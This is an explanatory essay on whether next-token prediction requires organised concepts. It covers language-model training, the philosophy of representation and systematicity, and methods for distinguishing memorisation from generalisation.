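# Does predicting the next token require organised concepts?

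## The argument that predicting text requires concepts

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on large language models. The core of each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers tune the weights until the network predicts an enormous body of text well. The finished system often gives good answers to questions that nobody has asked before.

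A common explanation of that success is roughly that nobody could store an answer to every possible question in a machine, so a machine that can handle new questions must hold something more general than answers, namely concepts organised so that the same ones apply to many questions. Critics think much less would be enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether that "must" is justified, and judging this requires some understanding of how prediction works.

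### From tokens to answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program that splits the text, called a tokeniser, does not always split it according to meaning. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). GPT-3 takes in "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this quirk explains much of the difficulty such models have had with long sums.

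The network represents each token as a list of numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses 12,288 numbers for each one. Those numbers pass through 96 layers of matrix multiplication, and the model then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary (UT Austin, *How models are made*, teaching slides, 2026). *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) uses the example "Thanks for all the". The model computes P(fish | Thanks for all the), the probability that "fish" comes next after those four words, and does the same for every other candidate.

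During training the real text supplies the right answer. The loss, a measure of how badly the model did, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(actual next token | text so far)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the model gave "fish" a probability of 1/2 and "fish" came next, the loss is 1 bit. If the probability had been 1/100, the loss would be about 6.6 bits, and if it had been 1, the loss would be zero. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

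Because the loss is logarithmic, a model minimises it by matching the true probability of each continuation, and picking out the most likely one is not enough. Suppose "fish" follows the phrase in 80 per cent of cases and "help" in the rest. A model that gives "fish" a probability of 0.8 and "help" 0.2 has an average loss of about 0.72 bits, the lowest possible. One that gives "fish" 0.99 and "help" 0.01 has an average loss of about 1.34 bits, because its loss is very high whenever "help" appears. However, the formula contains no term for truth, meaning or concepts, and any two mechanisms that yield the same probabilities have the same loss.

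To write, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text (Wollowski, *Large Language Models*, 2024). The system answers a question when an answer is the likely continuation, which it often isn't. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with no training beyond prediction. GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented passage about a president who resigned "under fire". If the text is laid out as a quiz, with the question followed by "Answer:", the most likely next tokens are those of an answer. Chatbot developers get the same effect more reliably through further training.

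### Storing answers and generalising

The simplest device that could play this game is a lookup table, which stores each input with its output and retrieves the output when the input recurs. For example, a table with 10,000 entries can give the correct sum for every ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 without any method of adding.

The corresponding idea for trained networks is memorisation, which means storing information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern predicts. A network generalises when it stores information about the process that produced the data, which also helps it predict examples that were not in its training data. The same network can do both, for example by reciting a famous speech from memory and adding numbers by a procedure.

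To find out which is going on, researchers test the network on examples they kept out of training. If they hold out, say, 3,000 of the 10,000 sums, a pure lookup table has nothing to retrieve for those sums. But if training includes every query the system will ever meet, along with its continuation, a table scores as well as any other system, and researchers can't tell the two apart from a perfect score.

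### The argument step by step

The reasoning sketched at the start has four parts.

1. Storage premise: possible queries are too many for any system to store an answer to each.
2. Success premise: the system answers well on queries whose answers it has not stored.
3. Organisation premise: only organised concepts could produce good answers over so wide a range of unstored queries.
4. Conclusion: the system has organised concepts.

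"Organised concepts" here are internal states that stand for features of the subject matter and that the system uses to produce answers, reusing and combining them across many queries. A state that only correlates with a feature does not qualify.

The conclusion follows from the success and organisation premises alone. The storage premise answers the objection that the system might have stored all the answers. It makes the success premise believable but does not prove it, because people ask many of the same questions. A system could have stored answers to a large share of these, even though it could never store answers to every possible question.

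This is a practical worry. SWE-bench tests models on repairing real bugs in public software projects, where the correct repairs are also public. According to UT Austin, co-creators of SWE-bench Verified, a vetted selection of the test's problems, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. One reason was that leading models could reproduce the official repair or the text of the problem from the task's identification code alone. A high score on such a test therefore reflects an unknown mix of skill and recall. Millière and Buckner report that many researchers want to rule out this kind of contamination by default before comparing models with people.

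The worry is strongest in a domain that training covers completely, because there the storage premise is false and the success premise has no unstored queries to apply to. If a network trained on such a domain still had organised concepts, something other than the number of possible questions would have to explain them.

### What its defenders hold

The best-known statement of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that a system trained to predict human text might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, replying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that gave rise to it. He granted that prediction is statistics, but said that to compress those statistics a system has to capture whatever in the world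 produces them. For human writing, that means people and their thoughts, feelings and ideas. He argued that a model that had captured enough about people could extrapolate, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree", to a person wiser than any who exists.

Sutskever's version of the argument relies on compression. A model with low loss on a text can be used to encode that text in few bits, since likely tokens get short codes. A lookup table of all the texts would predict them perfectly but compress nothing, because the table is as big as the texts. This version therefore excludes the table by requiring compression, whereas the numbered argument excludes it by counting queries. Sutskever's claim applies only to models that predict "well enough", and he named no level of loss at which understanding begins. A model could lower its loss a good deal by learning spelling, grammar and stock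 phrases.

In a later interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The remark compares models with people and does not retract his earlier argument. It does bear on the success premise, which requires good answers over a wide range, and on how wide that range was at the time.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a bolder version of the argument. Its example is a transcript, somewhere on the internet, in which a student questions an old physics professor, who thinks in silence and then replies. To predict the reply, a system has to predict how the professor will interpret the question, what they know and how they will apply it. A system that gets a novel reply right the first time it appears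 "must necessarily possess the ability to do novel reasoning about physics", at least as well as the professor. Requiring success on the first appearance rules out recall, so the example clearly shows that success would be an impressive ability. But it leaves open what kind of machinery could have that ability, and the organisation premise is a claim about the machinery.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander distinguishes what a process optimised a system to do from what happens inside the system as a result. Evolution optimised the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a maths problem is thinking about maths. Similarly, AI companies gave models a learning algorithm rather than writing everything they would need into a "giant lookup table", which would have been inefficient. Training on next-token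 prediction then shaped the network into whatever internal form predicted efficiently. On this view, calling the result "just a next-token predictor" mistakes the training criterion for a description of the mechanism.

That seems right as far as it goes, and it rules out the common but bad inference that a model trained to predict tokens must contain only token statistics. It doesn't support the opposite inference, that the model must contain organised concepts, because the training criterion is compatible with a collection of shortcuts as well as with a set of concepts. Alexander is careful to say only that the inside "probably looks like a world-model". For evidence, Alexander turns to studies of the insides of actual models, which are needed because the criterion alone can't settle the question.

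### What its critics hold

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how forms combine and without any reference to meaning. The paper called such a system a "stochastic parrot". The label has since come to suggest plain repetition, and El País explains it that way in *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview with Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist.

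Stitching is a more serious challenge to the argument than repetition, because a system that joins fragments can produce sentences that occur nowhere in its data. It could answer new queries without having stored the answers and without organised concepts. The critics can therefore accept the storage premise, and much of the success premise, and still reject the organisation premise.

Their case rests on three arguments. Models of the time had scored very well on tests of language understanding, but researchers who altered the test items to remove accidental cues found that the models had been relying on those cues. Readers also automatically imagine an author with beliefs and intentions behind any fluent text, so they find coherence whether or not anything put it there. The third argument is the most general. Languages pair form with meaning, but the training data contain only form, so Bender,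 Gebru and colleagues conclude that the model's text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the reader's mind or a model of the world.

Their reason for this last conclusion is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This supports denying communicative intent fairly directly, but denying a model of the world also requires assuming that patterns of form cannot carry enough information about the world for a network to reconstruct part of it. Sutskever rejects that assumption. The evidence from altered tests is solid for the tests concerned, but it comes from the generation of BERT (a Google model of 2018) and GPT-3. It shows that those systems took shortcuts on particular tasks, but not that they had nothing else.

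Bender has not changed position since. In the El País interview, Bender again says that language models only manipulate form, and Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that "AI" "does not actually answer your questions". If answering requires an intention to inform someone, the success premise is false by definition and no experiment could test it. The premise is more useful if answering well means producing output that a competent judge would mark correct.

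Millière and Buckner suggest making the dispute more tractable by treating mere retrieval as a null hypothesis and asking what evidence would refute it. Under this hypothesis, a model only retrieves, like the conversation machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. They think models can reproduce long passages of training text and can also blend patterns from it into new output.

### Pretraining and later training

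Unlike the four numbered steps, the claim that predicting text requires concepts specifies how the system was made. It is about systems shaped by prediction alone, whereas for today's chatbots next-token prediction is only the first stage of training. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, and developers then keep changing its weights. In the usual recipe, as UT Austin describes it, people first write ideal answers for the network to imitate. They then rank several of its answers, and a second model learns to reproduce the rankings. Then, in reinforcement learning, the network produces whole answers of its own, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For programming or mathematics, an automatic check, such as running tests on code, can replace the human rankings.

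Pretraining compares the model's prediction for each token with the token a person wrote. Reinforcement learning scores the result without needing a reference text, so it can reward a way of solving a problem that appears in no text.

How much this later training contributes depends partly on when a model was built. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the pretraining era to 2018–2023, when OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a million times between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and describes a shift since then to large amounts of reinforcement learning. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from later training alone. If that is correct, the difference in ability between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is not evidence about what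 next-token prediction produces.

Piper goes further and credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour of chatbots to the work done after pretraining. According to Astral Codex Ten, some of the article's readers objected that the later stages are additions to a system that still basically runs on next-token prediction. Piper's GPT-2 transcripts can't settle this disagreement because GPT-2 is, as Piper admits, a very weak predictor. Later training may build new concepts, or it may mostly bring out ones that pretraining had already formed. The cleanest evidence on whether prediction requires concepts therefore comes from base models and from small networks that researchers train only on prediction.

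### What "necessarily" could mean

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement uses "must necessarily", Sutskever uses "means", and Alexander uses "probably". These claims differ in strength, and at least three of them need to be distinguished.

Concepts might be necessary for any conceivable system that answers well. A single coherent description of a system that answers well without concepts would refute that claim, even if nobody could ever build the system. Block's machine is a possible counterexample.

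A more modest claim covers only machines that could be built within the limits of matter, energy and time, so a table too large for the universe is no objection to it. The claim would still be false if a compact machine could predict text without concepts, for example by using a large but manageable set of shallow rules that together happened to cover the cases.

An even more modest claim is that trained networks have organised concepts whenever they answer well over a wide range of questions. This is an empirical generalisation about what training produces. It can be true even if an engineer could design a system by hand that answers as well without concepts, provided that training does not produce such systems. A trained network that answers well over a wide range but relies on shortcuts throughout would count against the claim.

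Whatever is true of every conceivable system is true of every buildable one, and therefore of every network that training produces. The reverse doesn't follow, and ignoring this causes much confusion. A thought experiment can refute the claim about conceivable systems without refuting the claim about trained networks. Finding concepts in a hundred trained models would not show that every other machine needs them. The difference between the claims is clearest when a system can store the answer to every case. A perfect lookup table for a small domain like the 10,000 sums is easy to build, so concepts aren't necessary there for either conceivable or buildable systems, but training might still produce them.

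The parts of the argument meet their tests in the following places.

| Section | Part of the argument at stake |
|---|---|
| What it means for a predictor to have organised concepts | The conclusion: what would make it true or false |
| How memorisation is told apart from generalisation | The success premise: whether good answers go beyond stored ones |
| Whether every answer could be stored in advance | The storage premise, for conceivable and for buildable systems |
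| Whether new queries can be answered without concepts | The organisation premise: possible counterexamples |
| What accurate prediction requires a system to represent | The organisation premise: what mathematics can prove about any good predictor |
| Why networks that could memorise often generalise | The organisation premise for trained networks, including under complete coverage |
| What has been found inside trained models | The conclusion, checked directly in real networks |

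## What it means for a predictor to have organised concepts

There is no standard test for having a concept, so two people can agree about everything a language model does and still disagree about whether it has concepts. Philosophers of mind have proposed criteria for when an internal state stands for something, and for when concepts are organised, meaning that they can be reused and combined. Some of these criteria apply directly to neural networks.

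### Standing for something

Machine-learning researchers call almost any internal state of a network a "representation". In that sense every network has representations, including one that has only memorised its data, so finding them would prove nothing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes a stricter sense from cognitive science. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

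- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: S is able to exploit that information.
- Behaviour: exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in matters that involve z.
- Role: R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

"Information" here means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

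H(z) is the entropy of z, or the average surprise at learning its value. H(z | R) is the average surprise that remains once R is known. If half the texts that reach a translation program are in English and half are in French, the uncertainty about a text's language is 1 bit. Suppose some internal state of the program is on for 90 per cent of the French texts and 10 per cent of the English ones. Someone who can see whether the state is on still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the language. A state that was on equally often for both languages would carry none.

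Yetman's condition requires only that the mutual information be above zero. This is easy to meet, because almost everything correlates slightly with almost everything else. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so a text's language carries as much information about the program's state as the state does about the language, even though the language doesn't represent the state. The other three conditions therefore have to be the main way of distinguishing representation from correlation.

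Yetman illustrates them with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets, and also about the type of ink at the factory that printed it. Its owner can exploit the information about streets if they can navigate by the map, but not if they can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Navigating by it gets them to their destination from many starting points and despite small disturbances, which is what "robust" means here. The map also helps cause the turns they take. Nothing they do concerns the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

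Robust behaviour is one of the conditions, but Yetman denies that it is enough to prove that a representation is present. Suppose Maha is driving home from work along a memorised route when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school, which she has never done from there. She may succeed by using a map, on her phone or in her head. But she could also succeed by trying every possible road, or through a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere nearby. She could also fail despite having a perfect map, because the roads were closed. Whether a system has representations therefore depends on its internal workings, and its outputs can only make it more or less likely that it has them.

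A state that meets all four conditions counts as a representation. Yetman takes no position on whether the conditions are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation on some other account.

### The possibility of error

Harding had already proposed three similar criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) for a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

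Harding also says how to test them. To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read the property off the activations, then check that it succeeds on examples it has not seen. To test for use, they remove information about that property from the activations while changing as little else as possible. If the system then does worse at the task, it was using the information.

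Harding's criterion about misrepresentation has no counterpart in Yetman's list. Harding wants representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes, and imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical and a researcher who suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model has a state that represents a word's part of speech and can be wrong.

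Yetman objects that accuracy and success don't always go together. A traveller who always holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can use a map that gets only the highways right. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out criteria for when a model's internal states count as beliefs, treats Harding's extra criterion as redundant for its purposes.

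I think little depends on this disagreement here.

 

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) attributes to the philosopher Fred Dretske a traditional notion on which a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing something meant carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Mutual information, by contrast, is a statistical relation over many cases, so it allows mistakes in single cases. In the translation example, the state is on for one English text in ten, and if the program then treats such a text as French, it has misrepresented the language. Yetman's conditions therefore allow error but do not require it. Errors are still useful evidence, because if researchers set a state to a false value and the system goes wrong in just the way that value predicts, they have good grounds for saying what the state stands for.

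Harding and Yetman also differ on whether a representation must be useful across tasks. This difference matters more for the argument about concepts, because such reuse is part of what "organised" means. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so a state might represent part of speech when the model judges grammar but not when it translates. Yetman wants a representation to help explain behaviour across a range of tasks, as having a map of Toronto explains how someone can get between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

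### What makes a representation a concept

A state can represent something and still not be a concept. Grzankowski's *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes* (2022) quotes an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). When the brain works out where a sound is coming from, it uses representations of the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but nobody infers that this mechanism could also represent the speed of light or the distance between two other things. Grzankowski takes a similar example from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a creature might have a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks.

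Thoughts are more flexible, according to Evans. Someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. Evans's Generality Constraint requires that a person who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every other property G they can conceive of, and that b is F, for every other thing b they can think about. Each thought lies "at the intersection of two series of thoughts", one about the same thing and one about the same property.

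Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that the generality constraint becomes a definite claim only when someone has specified what counts as being able to have a thought, what having it involves, and which recombinations the thinker must manage and how many. Having a thought might involve knowing what would make it true, or something less demanding. "Caesar is prime" is grammatical, but it is unclear whether failing to think it should count against anybody. Strict answers to these questions make the constraint implausible even for people, and lax answers make it trivial. Evans conceded that it might be an ideal that real thought meets only approximately, and *The generality of particular thought* rejects the strong version in favour of a weaker one.

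This suggests treating a network's generality as a matter of degree. Researchers can choose a range of sensible recombinations, keep them out of training and count how many the network handles. Failing on a few odd ones would not show that it lacks concepts, since people would fail on some too.

### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) point out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". They use the term systematicity for this intrinsic connection between the ability to understand some sentences and the ability to understand certain others. They contrast it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A learner can memorise any part of a phrase book without the rest, and so, unlike a native speaker, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's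 cat is on Granny's mat. They explain systematicity by saying that the two thoughts about John and the girl are made of the same parts in different arrangements.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) accept that people learn vocabulary one word at a time, as if from a phrase book. A person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Having concepts is therefore compatible with storing a great deal item by item, provided the items can combine.

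Systematicity is especially useful where training covers every case, because arguments from it don't depend on how many sentences there are. Even in a tiny language, we can ask whether understanding one sentence is connected to understanding another. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish systematicity from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Arguments from productivity resemble the storage premise, because they rule out what they call the trick of "storing all the pairs that define a function".

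*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a language devised by Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned 100 separate meanings, while another might know the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, so checking whether their answers are right cannot distinguish them within this language. Evans proposed adding a word. If both speakers learn a new name from a single sentence, the second speaker should understand the other nine sentences that use it, while the first has learned only that one sentence. The alternative is to look inside the speaker for a structure that represents the words and how they combine.

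Fodor and Pylyshyn went much further and concluded that the mind cannot be a neural network of the kind researchers were then studying, unless the network merely implements a system of symbols. We can use systematicity as a criterion without accepting that conclusion, and then test whether a network meets it.

### Four grades of organisation

A system can meet some of these requirements and not others, so we distinguish four grades and illustrate each with multiplication of the whole numbers from 1 to 12.

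| Grade | What the system holds | In multiplication up to 12 × 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | Each query with its own answer | 144 separate products |
| Shared categories | Groups of inputs that get the same treatment | 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 under one entry, which leaves 78 entries |
| Reusable variables | States for separate features, which the system combines and uses in several tasks | A state for each factor, which also serves for adding and comparing |
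| Coherent model | Variables linked by the rules of the process that produced the text | Quantities that obey arithmetic throughout, so that division undoes multiplication |

The grades differ in how far the effects of a change would spread. Corrupting one stored pair changes one answer. Corrupting a shared category changes the answers for everything in the group together. Altering a reusable variable changes the results of every task that uses it, in ways that fit what the variable stands for. For example, if a network's state for the first number switches from 7 to 8, its answer to 7 × 5 should become 40 and its answer to 7 + 5 should become 13. In a coherent model, the effects also agree with one another, as they would in whatever the model describes.

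To have organised concepts, a predictor needs at least some reusable variables. The brain's representation of the speed of sound doesn't qualify because it is used for only one purpose. The numbered argument doesn't require a coherent model, but some of its defenders argue for one. Sutskever's "underlying reality" and the physics professor in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement both require a model of whatever produced the text. A network could have reusable variables for grammar, tone and topic without such a model, so evidence of organised concepts would not automatically support these stronger claims.

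A grade describes how a system handles a particular subject, so one system can have different grades for different subjects. Yetman accepts that language models sometimes just look up an answer, as people do when they recite something by rote, and argues only that they don't always do this.

### Understanding and consciousness

None of the four grades implies understanding or consciousness by definition. Yetman leaves open whether a model's representations count as concepts or understanding, and notes that representations need not be conscious. A weather simulation, for example, contains a detailed and fairly coherent model of the atmosphere, but hardly anyone believes it understands the weather or is conscious.

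Conversely, consciousness does not guarantee the free recombination that concepts require. Grzankowski describes looking at an array of coloured squares and seeing that two neighbouring squares match. A third square, further away, may be the same colour, but the viewer can't look closely at it and the first square at the same time. The viewer consciously sees each of the three squares but cannot visually represent the first and third as matching. On Evans's view, this lack of generality distinguishes perception from thought.

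The grades do bear on intelligence. Millière and Buckner describe psychologism, the view that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. They report a consensus among philosophers that Block's machine, which only retrieves stored answers, would not be intelligent. Someone who holds this view needs to know a model's grade before judging its intelligence, but may also want to know other things.

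### Two hard cases

Yetman uses a multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 as an example of a system without representations. The table has no answer to 13 × 12, whereas a system that represented numbers and had a procedure for combining them should do better.

This verdict is less secure if the system is never asked to multiply numbers above 12. The table's entry for 7 × 8 carries information about both factors, the system exploits that information, and the entry helps to cause the answer. Only the requirement of robust behaviour could still exclude the table, and Yetman says that robustness depends on the task and environment. The table never fails on its 144 products. Since Yetman's conditions are meant to be sufficient, they arguably count the table as a representation of numbers when it covers every question the system will be asked.

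The further requirements of reuse and recombination exclude a plain list of 144 pairs more clearly. No single state in the list stands for 7 in all the products that involve it, so the list has no representation of 7 to reuse in another task. Evans's method of adding a word also shows the difference. Suppose a system learns a new symbol, Q, from the single example Q × 2 = 14. A system with reusable variables has what it needs to work out that Q × 5 is 35. The list gains only the entry for Q × 2, which doesn't provide an answer for Q × 5.

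The other case is a translator that Yetman devised in reply to critics who compare language models to fuzzy hash tables, which group similar inputs together and give them similar outputs. The translator turns English words into French by comparing pairs of neighbouring letters. It stores "cat" under "ca" and "at", with the output "chat", and "kitten" under "ki", "it", "tt", "te" and "en", with the output "chaton". It has no entry for "kitty", but that word shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator groups the two together and correctly outputs "chaton".

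The translator got "kitty" right only because the word happens to be spelled like "kitten", so one verdict is that it has no concepts. Other words support this verdict. If "mitten" is also new to it, the translator will call a mitten a "chaton" with more confidence than it had about "kitty", because "mitten" shares four letter pairs with "kitten" and "kitty" shares only three. It cannot translate "feline", which shares no pairs with either entry.

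Yetman concludes that the groups are already representations, because the translator compares each new word with stored features of earlier words and computes its output from the match. On this view, approximate retrieval is one way of using representations, not an alternative to them.

The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different features. The groups represent spelling, since they carry information about it and reliably guide the translator's behaviour wherever spelling matters. They also carry a little information about young cats, but "mitten" and "feline" show that they don't support robust behaviour in relation to young cats. The translator's shared categories are therefore categories of letters. It still answers a query whose answer it never stored, so a single success of this kind doesn't require organised concepts. To reach the grade of reusable variables, it would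 need something like separate states for "young" and "cat", which it could also use to translate "puppy" or to say which of two animals is likely to be older.

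## How memorisation is told apart from generalisation

If a language model continues "one, two, three, four" with "five, six, seven, eight", it has almost certainly reproduced a line from its training data. It may have stored that line, but it would write the same thing if it had only learned to count. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) point out in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* that this ambiguity makes reproduction hard to interpret as evidence of memorisation.

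The success premise is about answers the system has not stored, so testing it requires a way to tell whether a model has memorised an answer or generalised to it. The main methods all compare how well a model predicts a text with an estimate of how well it would have predicted that text without storing it. They differ mostly in how they get the estimate.

### Extraction

The most common test asks a model to finish a passage from its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that they would produce exactly the next 50:

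p(next 50 tokens) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

A model's chance of reproducing a 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given everything before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of reproducing the whole passage. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of reproducing it, which takes an average of about 87 per cent per token. Prose is rarely that predictable to a reader who has not seen it before.

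Shorter passages are much easier to guess without having memorised them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 similar ones from entries dated after the data ended. The model reproduced the last 10 tokens of 7.54 per cent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the later passages, was 1.84 per cent. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the false positives came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

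Cooper (2026) writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before counting text as memorised. Cooper disputes another 2026 study, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book after some extra training. That study counted any run of five matching words and pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the text the model was supposed to recall. Cooper accepts that the models may well have memorised a great deal, but does not accept that this procedure can measure it.

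A model can also produce a sentence because of the prompt, even if it hasn't memorised the sentence. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will repeat it whether or not the sentence was in its training data. The prompt's effect is less obvious when a method searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a longer target sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors used such a method to get a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of Llama 2 13B, a model released by Meta. The model may have memorised that line, but the method can't show that it did, because it also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

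Extraction tests can support a claim of memorisation but can't rule it out, because a model may have stored a passage in a form that the chosen prompt doesn't elicit.

### Training without the example

A more direct approach is to train the model again without the text in question. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as a difference between two averages:

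mem(x) = accuracy on x of models trained with x − accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x for which the model's top guess is right. Training a new pair of models for every document would take too much compute, so the researchers trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any given document, roughly 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not.

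A news report written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it got about 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that were not. An automatically generated item about stock options scored only 0.036. The data contained many items that differed from it in little more than the company's name and a few numbers, so a model that had not trained on it could learn from the others.

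So a low score is ambiguous too. The model may have learned a general pattern or stored the wording from another copy. Some of the hardest documents also scored low because the models could not learn them even when trained on them.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tried to remove the other copies as well. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (weights), collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete word for word, deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the sequences. That fell to about 1 per cent when they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence.

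The researchers took a random sample of the survivors, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-copies every time. Under the strictest deletion, more of the survivors were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of what they call creative generalisation, a completion that neither neighbouring texts nor an obvious pattern could explain. Whether a text counts as "held out" therefore depends on how different it has to be from everything in the training data.

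### Counting memory in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation as an amount of information. Their example is a training text containing a request for 2 to the power of 100 and the 31-digit answer. A model that produces those digits might have stored them or calculated them, and only digits it could not have calculated should count as memorised from that text.

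They therefore separate generalisation from what they call unintended memorisation, the information a model holds about its particular dataset beyond the general pattern. To estimate unintended memorisation for a text, they use a reference model that stands in for that pattern:

unintended memorisation = bits to encode the text with the reference model − bits to encode it with both models

The number of bits is the loss from the first section, −log₂ p, summed over the whole text. "With both models" means using whichever model gives the text the higher probability. If a sentence takes 40 bits with the reference model and 25 with the model under study, the model under study holds 15 bits about that sentence that the general pattern doesn't supply.

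Nobody has a perfect description of the general pattern in real text. Morris and colleagues instead use a model trained on much more data, so their estimates depend partly on how good that model is. An artificial language avoids this problem because its designers know the pattern exactly.

Wang and colleagues built such a language from 60 words in six categories of ten, called A, B, C, D, E and U. A grammatical string contains one word from each of A to E, in that order, with a U word at the beginning or the end. With ten choices for each of the six words and two places for the U word, there are 2,000,000 grammatical strings. The training data contained 1,000,000 of them.

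| What the predictor knows | Probability it gives a training string | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vocabulary | 1 in 60⁶ | 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 |
| The grammar, but not which strings were in training | 1 in 2,000,000 | log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 |
| Exactly which strings were in training | 1 in 1,000,000 | log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 |

Perfect knowledge of the grammar lowers the loss by 14.51 bits per string and can't lower it further, because all 2,000,000 strings are equally likely under the grammar. If a network's average loss on its training strings is 20.4 bits per string, about the last half bit of the reduction must come from memorising those particular strings. Memorisation can lower the loss by at most one bit here, because the training data contained half of the strings the grammar allows.

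A network with a loss above 20.93 bits on the training strings could still have memorised some of them while learning only part of the grammar. Held-out strings help to detect this. A network that has learned the grammar perfectly also has a loss of 20.93 bits on held-out strings, while a bare list of the training strings gives them zero probability and so has infinite loss. In the largest of the three networks that Wang and colleagues trained on this language, the loss was eventually below 20.93 bits on training strings and above it on held-out strings, a clear sign of memorisation at the expense of the grammar.

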